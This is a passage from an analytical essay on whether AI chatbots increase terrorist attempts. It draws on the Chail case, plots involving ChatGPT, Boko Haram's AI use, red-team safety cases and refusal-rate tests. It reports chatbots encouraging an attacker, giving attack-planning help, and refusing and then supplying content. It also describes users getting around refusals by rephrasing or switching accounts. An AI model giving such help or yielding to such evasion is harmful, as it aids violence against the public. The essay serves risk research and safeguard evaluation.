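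Dukić and colleagues write that Chail's fantasy grew, through his conversations with Sarai, into a belief system that made the killing seem moral. Gizmodo reported that prosecutors claimed he hadn't decided to act until he told the chatbot. The dates in Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, don't fit either account well. Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2. The judge found that the idea also came before Chail's psychosis.

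The court record supports the view that the chatbot, Sarai, encouraged Chail. Three days after joining, he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On December 17 he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The technology site Fudzilla, citing the *Independent*, reports that the chatbot answered "that's very wise", but the judge did not mention this reply. On December 22 Chail asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could.

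Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot could have affected him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought a lonely, suicidal person would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail also told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor". The chatbot may therefore have made the likelihood of dying, which strongly deters most people from carrying out an attack, attractive to Chail.

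The same chatbot may also have helped stop Chail. On December 11, when he said he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided he wasn't a killer, and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

Chail's case gives only weak support to the idea that the chatbot Sarai replaced people who would have objected to his plans. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. But weeks before he installed the app, he had the crossbow sent to a workplace rather than his home, so he was already hiding his plans. His isolation had also begun earlier, after he left college and his twin sister went to university. We can't tell from the record whether, without the chatbot, he would have confided in someone or carried on in silence.

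### Bringing violence to mind

A person with a grievance might not think of violence until it came up in a conversation. Researchers could test this by having aggrieved people discuss their problem with either a chatbot or another person, then asking them to list everything they might do about it. If violent options came up more often after the chatbot conversations, that would be evidence of an effect. In real conversation logs, the simplest check is whether the user or the chatbot mentioned violence first.

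In the messages that the judge described, Chail was the one who brought up assassination. Dukić and colleagues report that none of the ten systems suggested or encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued strongly for legal means. But they also report that 29 high-risk replies, 26 of them from Arya, encouraged preparation for warfare or vigilante groups, which fits poorly with the first finding. Such a reply can give a user the idea of armed conflict even if it recommends no attack.

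Thoughts of killing someone are so common that people rarely need a chatbot to give them the general idea of violence. A chatbot would be more likely to matter by making the idea specific, for instance by supplying a target or a story in which the attacker is a hero. Chail already had his own story, drawn from the Amritsar massacre and *Star Wars*, before he started talking to Sarai. News coverage could also make the idea specific for people who never use a chatbot.

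### Why a chatbot might matter less, or more, than propaganda

Conversations with AI probably have small effects on whether people intend to attack, because people usually become terrorists through a mix of friends, relatives, group pressure and chance. Communication technology has helped that process along more often than it has caused it.

Media research supports the same conclusion. Researchers have largely abandoned an early theory that messages act on their audience directly, like an injection. People ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and check it against the views of people they know. Earlier fears that precisely targeted online messages would sway whole populations proved exaggerated. AI lets extremists produce far more propaganda, but it also lets everyone else produce more content, and people have no more time to read than before.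 Some movements may also distrust AI. Jihadists, for example, look to religious authorities and are unlikely to accept a machine as one.

Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot answers the doubt someone has just raised, at any hour and in private, where nobody else can disagree. To measure how much this responsiveness adds, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared conversations with fixed messages from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o (a gain of 2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points), so a fixed message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

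Attention is probably a bigger difference. Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to read and reply, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to persuade strangers, but much less of one for companion apps, whose users choose to talk to them, as Chail did with Sarai for three weeks.

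Limited-effects research is also a reason to worry about chatbots agreeing with their users. If people select and remember whatever fits their beliefs, they would choose a partner that always agrees. We should then expect chatbots to change few people's minds but reinforce what many already believe, which would make agreement more important than persuasion.

Even if radicalization depends on other people, a chatbot can send a user to them. In conversations about misogyny, mainstream systems directed analysts to online men's communities and to influencers such as Andrew Tate. When Allen tried a Character.ai persona modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, it recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. Allen found little sign that terrorists were building their own recruitment chatbots, and thought the Evola persona might well be a joke.

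### AI as a source of grievance

AI could also make more people want to commit violence through its effects on society, apart from any conversation. It can eliminate jobs, concentrate wealth in a few companies, and raise electricity prices in towns with data centers. Governments use it for surveillance and in war. When an algorithm helps make a decision, it can also be hard to tell who is responsible, so angry people may target someone visible, such as an executive or a local politician.

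Two incidents in April 2026 fit this description. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

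In the formula for expected attacks, new grievances could increase the starting population *N* or the share *i* who form an intention. Two incidents are too few to show that either has increased. Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, and almost none of them become violent. Some attackers might also have found another cause without AI, in which case AI would have changed their target but not the number of attackers.

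### From opinion to action

Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions, which are weakly linked to actions, so their results could easily mislead. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both. AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

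The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

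If the same pattern held for violence, people who already approve of it would matter more than people newly persuaded. But signing a petition is legal, takes a minute, and was possible as soon as the conversation ended. The effect was weaker when acting took slightly more effort. When participants could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, on child poverty, was excluded.

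Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, when they could donate again, the effect was no longer detectable. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts. Talking to an AI model that argued for a conspiracy had little effect on what participants wrote, even though it had changed what they believed.

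In the invented country, ten of the 1,000,000 believers attempt an attack each year. If chatbots persuaded another 100,000 people of the belief, and these people acted at the same rate as existing believers, there would be one more attempt a year. This estimate is generous, because it assumes the new believers' belief lasts and is as strong as that of existing believers.

Now suppose that chatbots persuade nobody new but lead one in a thousand existing believers to form an intention they wouldn't otherwise have formed. The number of people with an intention doubles from 1,000 to about 2,000. If the newcomers are as likely as the original 1,000 to prepare and then attempt an attack, attempts double to 20. If they are only half as likely to take each of those two steps, the increase is 2.5 attempts instead of ten. In both cases the effect does more harm than 100,000 converts would, even though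 it is too small to show up in an opinion poll.

Current experiments cannot show whether chatbots push a few people who already approve of violence into forming an intention to commit it. To detect a rise in that intention from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, researchers would need about 23,500 such people in each group, and honest answers from them. The experiments do make it unlikely that a few conversations turn large numbers of ordinary people toward violence.

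They also don't show whether chatbots prevent more intentions than they create. If chatbots talked 100 of the original 1,000 people out of their intention, and those 100 had been as likely as the rest to attempt an attack, attempts would fall from ten to nine. By Chail's own account, a chatbot's remark that his purpose was to live helped change his mind when he was already inside the castle grounds.

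## Whether AI help turns intentions into preparation and attempts

Most people who intend an attack never prepare for one. In the invented country, 900 of the 1,000 people with an intention never prepare, and 90 of the 100 who prepare never make an attempt. AI help could change both numbers without changing anyone's beliefs, because these people already intend an attack and don't need to be persuaded.

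### How help could lead to an attempt

The simplest way AI help can turn intentions into attempts is by reducing the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit policy organization, argues that the effort of preparing an attack used to put some extremists off. AI also shortens the preparation time, which gave people a chance to reconsider and the authorities a chance to notice.

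Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are preparing attacks, and that each month 5% of those remaining change their minds or are arrested. If preparation takes a year, 54 of them reach the point of an attempt. Halving that time raises the number to 74. However, AI mostly speeds up reading and planning. Learning faster won't help people avoid arrest if the main risk comes from buying materials, or overcome their doubts if those are strongest on the last day.

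AI help can also prevent failures that would otherwise end an attempt. A failed experiment can injure the person, use up their money or convince them that the project is hopeless. A former fighter with Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Someone who can find out what went wrong may also try again after a failure instead of giving up.

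Finally, a person who lacks some skill may have to recruit someone who has it, and that person might refuse, tell others or turn out to be an informant. If a plot needs two helpers and each has a 20% chance of giving it away, it stays secret 64% of the time. If a chatbot replaces one of them, that rises to 80%. But a chatbot can replace an adviser more easily than a supplier or a driver. Companions also push each other on, as the militants did with al-Balawi, who was ashamed to refuse their bomb. Someone who plans alone with a chatbot is safer from informants but doesn't feel that pressure, so having fewer accomplices could also prevent some attempts.

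### Real and perceived capability

Perceived capability is what a person believes they can do. As in the threshold model described earlier, it affects whether they start, while their real capability affects whether they succeed.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Each has a 5% chance of success and knows it, and ten of them try. An AI model then gives all 100 fluent but useless advice. Their real chance stays at 5%, but they now believe it is 30%, and another 15 try. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 1.25.

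AI help can also prevent attempts. Someone who overrates a bad plan may drop it after learning from a model why it won't work. Accurate advice would then discourage people who overestimate themselves and encourage those who underestimate themselves, and nobody knows which group is larger.

According to The Decoder's account of Juelich's interviews, one Boko Haram faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The commanders evidently had too much confidence in the idea. They could replace the men they lost, whereas a lone attacker who had a comparable accident would probably not have tried again.

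Researchers have rarely known what attackers thought of their chances of success, because few attackers write this down. Chatbot logs could be a better record. If someone asks a chatbot whether a plan would work and then starts buying materials, the order of events at least suggests that the answer mattered to them.

### Plots that involved AI

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, has collected plots in which the plotters used generative AI. Its report *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (October 2026) counts at least eleven such plots by terrorists and extremists in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and analyzes twelve. Thomas Renard and two colleagues chose cases in which AI had an operational role, and left out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. They open with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August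 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI in planning it, but most details are still secret.

A separate review by the analysts Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in number during 2025. As summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), plotters used AI to learn faster, research and plan, visualize scenarios and get step-by-step guidance. These are all forms of preparation, but people also use chatbots for them in ordinary life, so we can't tell from the list how many of the plotters would have stopped without AI.

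"Plot" covers attacks that police prevented as well as those that people carried out. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a case outside the two regions that ICCT studied, in which a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. There is enough public information about two American attacks from earlier that year to ask what the AI changed.

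### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries, according to the Associated Press' *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (2025). In his notes, he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and wrote about the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

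Livelsberger already had an attack in mind when he consulted the chatbot. His question about Arizona matches his first target, the glass skywalk at the Grand Canyon, and SAN's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack* reports that his questions date from when he was considering that target. Investigators don't know why he later chose Las Vegas, according to Scripps News.

Livelsberger would probably have acted anyway. He questioned ChatGPT for about an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Catalini's *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* reports that the Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer", while OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only supplied information that was already public. The Counter Extremism Project argues that the same research would otherwise have taken him much longer and aroused some suspicion. ChatGPT probably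 did save him time, but within about a day at the end of December he bought two guns, collected the truck and bought explosive material, and it is hard to believe that a few more hours of searching the web would have stopped him.

According to The Black Vault, a site that publishes government records, he moved his truck reservation from December 30 to December 28. This is the one sign of haste, and nothing connects it to ChatGPT.

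Livelsberger may also have overestimated what he could do. OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025) reports that investigators suspected he had planned a more damaging attack, but that the device was crude and the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the blast. However, police also said that, according to his writings, he hadn't meant to kill anyone else, in which case he may have got roughly the result he wanted.

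### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured others and wrecked the building. Bartkus believed that it is wrong to bring people into existence without their consent and better not to exist. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accuses Daniel Park, a 32-year-old who shared these beliefs, of supplying large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched powerful explosions three days before Park came to stay with him in January.

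By then, Park had been buying the chemical for more than two years. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) dates his first purchase to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had been posting in a forum for people opposed to procreation for nearly a decade, and relatives said he and Bartkus had been visiting each other for at least a year. The beliefs and at least part of the preparation therefore came before the known AI use.

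It is less clear when Bartkus himself decided to attack. His questions in January show that he was interested in a powerful explosion, but not that he had chosen the clinic or even settled on an attack. His father said Bartkus's behavior had changed dramatically in the last year. NBC Palm Springs (2025) also mentions published reports that a woman in Washington state may have influenced his decision. With a close ally, an acquaintance and an ideology all pushing him toward an attack, a single conversation about chemistry is unlikely to have turned his wish into a plan.

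AI also didn't remove the delays that the Counter Extremism Project describes. Almost four months passed between the chatbot questions and the bombing. Bartkus still needed a supplier, and the two men spent part of that winter running experiments in his family's garage. His relatives knew about the experiments and had time to intervene, but they didn't report any concerns.

Bartkus would probably have attempted an attack without AI. According to the criminal complaint, he asked how to make the blast as powerful as possible, so AI might have made the bomb more powerful. Nobody has shown that it did, and a trial won't settle the question because Park died in custody weeks after prosecutors charged him, as SAN's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports.

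### Fighters who were already committed

The most detailed evidence on how violent people use AI comes from the war in northeast Nigeria. For *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. She had worked on the group for almost a decade, and told France 24 that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

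The former members described AI use before, during and after operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists help with explosives, captured weapons, battlefield tactics and reviews of what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up specialist units to question the chatbots and pass answers to commanders. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists came with laptops to train selected leaders of one faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province. One session had around 30 to 50 participants. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users got around the refusal or switched accounts.

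All of these people had joined an armed group before they used AI for its operations. Lower-ranking fighters generally weren't allowed to use the tools, so personal access to them can hardly explain why most fighters fought. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* attributes the steady supply of recruits in the region to extreme poverty, missing public services and abuses by security forces. Juelich's study is therefore good evidence that AI can help committed fighters, but it provides little evidence about whether AI creates new ones. Juelich interviewed only people who had been members, so the study also couldn't have detected people whom AI had kept out of the group or drawn into it.

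We don't know how large the improvement was. The former members spoke of more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks, but Juelich doesn't claim to have measured the gain or say that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. The foreign trainers who taught commanders to use chatbots may well have taught them other things too, which could explain some of the improvement.

AI could still have increased the number of attacks without bringing in new recruits. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. A force of 200 could in principle mount ten attacks of that size instead of one. The share of Nigerians who take up violence would be the same, but each fighter would take part in more attacks, or the group would survive longer to carry them out. This change would show up only in an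 attempt rate that counts attacks rather than people.

### The argument from simple weapons

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much, because attackers usually choose methods that are cheap, simple and reliable. Such weapons score well on Newman and Clarke's MURDEROUS criteria. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke cite a similar list from the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that violent groups typically adopt technologies that are fairly cheap, portable, and easy to get, hide and use.

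On the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a rented truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had used smart glasses to scout the area, but driving the truck required no technical advice.

If attackers prefer simple weapons as strongly as sceptics think, that preference affects the attempt rate even more than the choice of weapon. Long before chatbots, nearly everyone with a violent intention had access to simple means of attack. Those who didn't act were presumably held back by something other than a lack of means, such as fear or moral doubt, and better advice on complicated weapons wouldn't have changed their minds.

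This reasoning overlooks people who don't think a simple attack is worth dying or going to prison for. Someone who dreams of killing thousands may regard a knife as pointless, and might act only if they could get something much more destructive. Such people are probably rare, but they are the marginal attackers who matter in Righetti's model. A chatbot itself also meets most of Cronin's criteria. It costs little or nothing, anyone can use it, and it can help plan a simple attack as readily as a complicated one.

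Sceptics have a better reply in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't easily write down. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State became expert at building vehicle bombs through trial and error. Late in the battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers were dead. Written instructions could not replace them. A chatbot is more like a tutor than a manual because it can respond to a description of what went wrong, but it can't practise for someone. The Nigerian factions' need for trainers and specialist units suggests that even using a chatbot well takes some practice.

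Enthusiasm for AI may also exceed skill in using it. In June 2025, a magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the statement. The permissible uses it suggested included generating ideas for a modest fashion business.

Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the more likely ones only moderately so. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher quoted in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), similarly calls it a "force multiplier" that improves existing tactics and doesn't create new forms of terrorism. Both judgments concern what attackers can do, but AI could also lead more people to use existing tactics, even if it didn't improve them.

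Small improvements can also compound, as Broekaert and Clarke acknowledge. If preparation has four steps and AI makes people 10% more likely to complete each one, 46% more people will complete all four, even though someone studying any single step would see little difference.

### Why case collections give no attempt rate

ICCT's collection is useful for learning how plotters use AI, but not for learning whether AI makes people more likely to plot, because everyone in it had already been caught or had already acted. Suppose AI advice led ten people to start preparing an attack and convinced ten others that theirs would fail. Police might find the first ten, but the others would have committed no attack and would probably never come to anyone's attention, so a collection of plots would include only the cases where AI helped.

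It also has no comparison group. A finding that 60% of plotters had used a chatbot for their plans or beliefs would mean little if 60% of non-violent extremists of the same age and ideology had done the same. If only 30% of those extremists had, AI use would be associated with plotting, but the plotting might have come before the AI use. Gill, Corner and colleagues found that terrorists tended to look for information online when their method required it, and people who have already decided to attack presumably have more questions for a chatbot too.

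Chatbot use is rising among people of every kind. If there were 100 plots every year and the share involving a chatbot rose from 5% to 40%, the number of AI-assisted plots would rise from five to 40 even though the total stayed the same. The rise could be faster among terrorism suspects because many are young, and young people tend to adopt new technology early. EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* reports that almost a third of terrorism suspects in the European Union in 2024 were under 20. Police have also become more likely to look for chatbot records. After the Las Vegas explosion, McMahill's department shared what it had learned with other forces.

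Definitions also affect the count. Las Vegas police described Livelsberger's explosion as a premeditated attack but didn't call it terrorism, according to Fox News. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether to include it in a collection of extremist plots.

The total number of attacks, with and without AI, is too unstable to help us avoid these problems. EconoTimes reports European Commission figures of 120 incidents in the EU in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Even if the threat stayed the same, chance would typically move an annual total of 58 up or down by seven or eight. ICCT's dozen plots are spread over nearly two years and two continents. If AI had caused a quarter of them, we couldn't distinguish those three extra plots from ordinary variation.

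Security services' threat assessments offer a rough check on whether the total number of attackers has risen. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, analyzed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that threat assessments were broadly stable from the previous year. This is evidence against a sudden, large increase in attackers. But most of the reports came out in 2025, too early to cover much of the period after AI-assisted plots became more common, and the services assessed the overall threat rather than the effect of AI.

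### Sorting cases by what would have happened

Collections of cases would be more informative if researchers recorded what each person would probably have done without AI. A simple scheme for recording this needs three codes.

| Code | Evidence for it | Effect on the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Would have acted anyway | A target, materials or a date before any AI use, and other sources for the same help | None |
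| Acted sooner or more ambitiously | A plan that existed before, then a faster schedule or a bigger aim after AI advice | Mostly changes the timing or the harm |
| Would not have acted | A long-standing wish, a specific obstacle that stopped the person, and a start soon after AI removed it | Adds an attempt |

To use the scheme, a researcher would first date the earliest sign of intention, the first use of AI for the attack, and each important step of preparation. The researcher would then ask what the person lacked before using AI, whether they followed its advice, and how easily they could have got the same help elsewhere. Two people should code each case separately, because their expectations can easily bias their judgment of what would have happened without AI. Where evidence is missing, they should enter "unknown", as in the Montreal case until more details come out. Researchers also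 need a way to record AI responses that steered someone away from an attack, as when Chail credited a chatbot's remark with making him stop.

By these standards, Livelsberger would have acted anyway. Bartkus probably would have too, perhaps with a less powerful bomb. The former Boko Haram members mostly fall under the second code, since they were already fighting and reported that AI made them better at it. None of these cases is a convincing example of someone who would not have acted without AI.

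The second and third codes are hard to separate. In the earlier example, AI cut preparation from a year to six months, and the number of people who made an attempt rose from 54 to 74. Without AI, 20 of those 74 would have changed their minds or been arrested during the extra six months, but their files would look the same as those of the other 54, who only acted sooner.

Coders can deal with this by giving each case a probability instead of a single label. If each of ICCT's twelve plots had a 5% chance of having happened only because of AI, the expected number of additional plots would be 0.6. At 25%, it would be three. There is too little public evidence on most plots to tell which probability is closer.

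## How refusals, monitoring and reporting change the number of attempts

If AI help leads some people to attempt attacks they otherwise wouldn't, withholding it should stop at least a few of them. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run automated filters on conversations, ban users who keep asking, and sometimes report them to the police. These safeguards mostly make getting help slower, riskier or more annoying, and rarely make it impossible, so their effect depends on how many people give up.

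### Safeguards as a cost in time

Clymer and colleagues based their example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, on how long safeguards delay an attacker. A hypothetical developer pays a "red team" to get past the safeguards and records how long its members take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. If they would have lost an account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new one.

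The developer then estimates the annual harm in three situations: with no assistant, with an assistant that answers everything, and with an assistant that has safeguards. Each estimate has the same form:

**annual harm = a × D × average of p(t)**

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who works on the attack for a time *t*. The average is over how long people are willing to work, which experts have to estimate. Only *p(t)* changes between situations. For the assistant with safeguards, the developer starts from the curve for the unprotected assistant and adds the time spent evading the safeguards. If someone would reach a certain chance of success after one month with the unprotected assistant, and evasion takes two more months, they need three months to reach the same chance.

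Subtracting the harm with no assistant gives the uplift. (The printed formula for harm with no assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one. This must be a slip, because an unprotected assistant would then have an uplift of zero.)

In the invented country, ten people a year attempt an attack. Suppose that five of them will work on it for one month, two for three months, two for six months and one for a year, and that anyone who finishes the work succeeds.

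| Situation | Months needed | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 3 | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 6 | 3 |

The unprotected assistant adds four successful attacks a year. Safeguards that add three months of work reduce that number to two, because two of the people are willing to work for three months but not six. The person willing to work for a year succeeds with no assistant, with the unprotected assistant and with the safeguarded one.

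This result depends heavily on the estimate of attackers' patience. If the two who drop out had been willing to work for six months, the safeguards would have prevented nothing. The red team can't show how patient attackers are, because its members are paid to keep going. The developer therefore measures how long evasion takes and relies on experts to judge how many attackers would persist that long.

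Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This leaves out fear of arrest and the possibility that a refusal makes someone reconsider. They also assume that people make the same requests however long evasion takes. Taken literally, that assumption could produce a negative uplift. If evasion took a year, the attack would take 15 months and nobody in the example would finish, although one person would have succeeded without the assistant. In reality, that person would stop using the assistant and go back to other sources.

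Another assumption is that attempts are independent, but someone who finds a way past the safeguards can share it. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately, with safeguards that suddenly stop working for everyone. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, since attackers still need time to do the work, so a developer who can respond within one month would be quick enough. The simulation assumes that news of the failure doesn't lead anyone new to try.

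The table keeps the number of attempts at ten in every row, which can understate the benefit of safeguards as well as the danger from AI. Suppose the unprotected assistant attracted ten more people with the same mix of patience, so that ten attacks succeeded instead of five. If the safeguards deterred all ten newcomers, three attacks would succeed, so the safeguards would prevent seven. If they deterred none, six would succeed, so the safeguards would prevent four. With the number of attempts fixed at ten, the calculated benefit would be two attacks prevented.

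### How often chatbots refuse

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its staff posed as would-be attackers and tried one scenario on each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that every system's safeguards responded, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but that the testers got past them every time. Each system produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO thought assembling it would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

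Four scenarios are too few to give a refusal rate. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO didn't test every step of the plans and found errors in some details. OpenAI and Google replied that GAO had used older versions of their models.

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, published a larger test it had conducted with CNN. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland tested ten chatbots. According to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

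ChatGPT was among the eight, although Dukić and colleagues had found no high-risk replies among its 180. The difference probably comes from what the testers asked. Dukić and colleagues' analysts raised extremist ideas, while the CCDH and CNN researchers asked for advice on targets and weapons. A chatbot can reject an ideology and still answer a practical question without recognizing its purpose. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* also lists Replika, the app on which Chail created Sarai, among the ten.

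Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the largest of these tests. The London nonprofit gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts, with no follow-up questions. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of questions about knives.

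Most of the 27 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and only four were closed. The average therefore doesn't measure how often a typical user of a popular chatbot would get help. In October, Tech Against Terrorism extended its testing to more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model could fail by giving a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that refuses nearly every request can therefore still fail.

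All three tests show that help was available, but not that anyone would act on it, because auditors and researchers with no wish to hurt anyone played the attackers. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user can go from "a vague violent impulse" to an actionable plan within minutes. CCDH's test supports the claim that a chatbot can supply a plan that quickly, but it did not measure whether a person with a vague impulse would ask for one, believe it and start work. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes Emily Klein, a researcher at the counter-extremism organization Moonshot, who said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

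Refusal rates also don't convert directly into the added time or effort that Clymer and colleagues use. If each request independently had a 57% chance of refusal, someone who asked three times would have only a 19% chance of being refused every time. Real refusals aren't independent, since a model that rejects a question once will probably reject it again, but the person can also ask a different model. GAO's 12 hours is closer to the kind of figure the calculation uses. In the invented example, safeguards that added 12 hours instead of three months would prevent none of the five successful attacks.

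However, GAO's testers were professionals who had no reason to fear arrest. A frightened or half-hearted person might stop at the first refusal. If this is common, safeguards could prevent many attempts even though a determined tester gets past them in an afternoon. Time-based estimates miss this effect, and so do tests in which researchers keep asking until they get an answer.

### Conversations that expose the user

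Someone who plans an attack alone, with a library book or a manual on their own computer, may reveal the plan to nobody, but discussing it with a commercial chatbot creates a record that the company can read. AI can therefore reduce attempts by exposing people who would otherwise have stayed hidden, even if its answers are useful to them.

Threat assessors already look for leakage, which is when an attacker reveals intentions to others before an attack. A researcher who counts only explicit statements of a plan will find less leakage than one who also counts vague hints to friends or posts that praise earlier killers. Rates also depend on where researchers look, since messages on a seized phone may not have been visible to anyone before the attack. Chail told the chatbot Sarai that he was an assassin almost three weeks before he entered the castle grounds, but this did not prevent the attempt.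 His statement was leakage if telling a chatbot counts as telling others.

A conversation with a chatbot can help prevent an attack only if someone flags it, reports it and acts on the report. Suppose AI help doubles the number of attempts in the invented country from ten to 20. Of those 20 attackers, 60% discuss their plans with a chatbot whose developer monitors conversations. The developer flags half of them and reports 60% of those it flags, and the police stop 80% of the people reported. Although none of these rates is especially low, the police would stop only about three of the 20 attempts, and they would have to stop ten to cancel out the effect of the AI help.

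Companies can't simply report everyone their software flags. If all 100 million adults in the invented country used a chatbot and 100 were preparing an attack, a filter that caught 90% of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag 90 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but they would have to decide which disturbing conversations are fiction, research, or anger that will pass.

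### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

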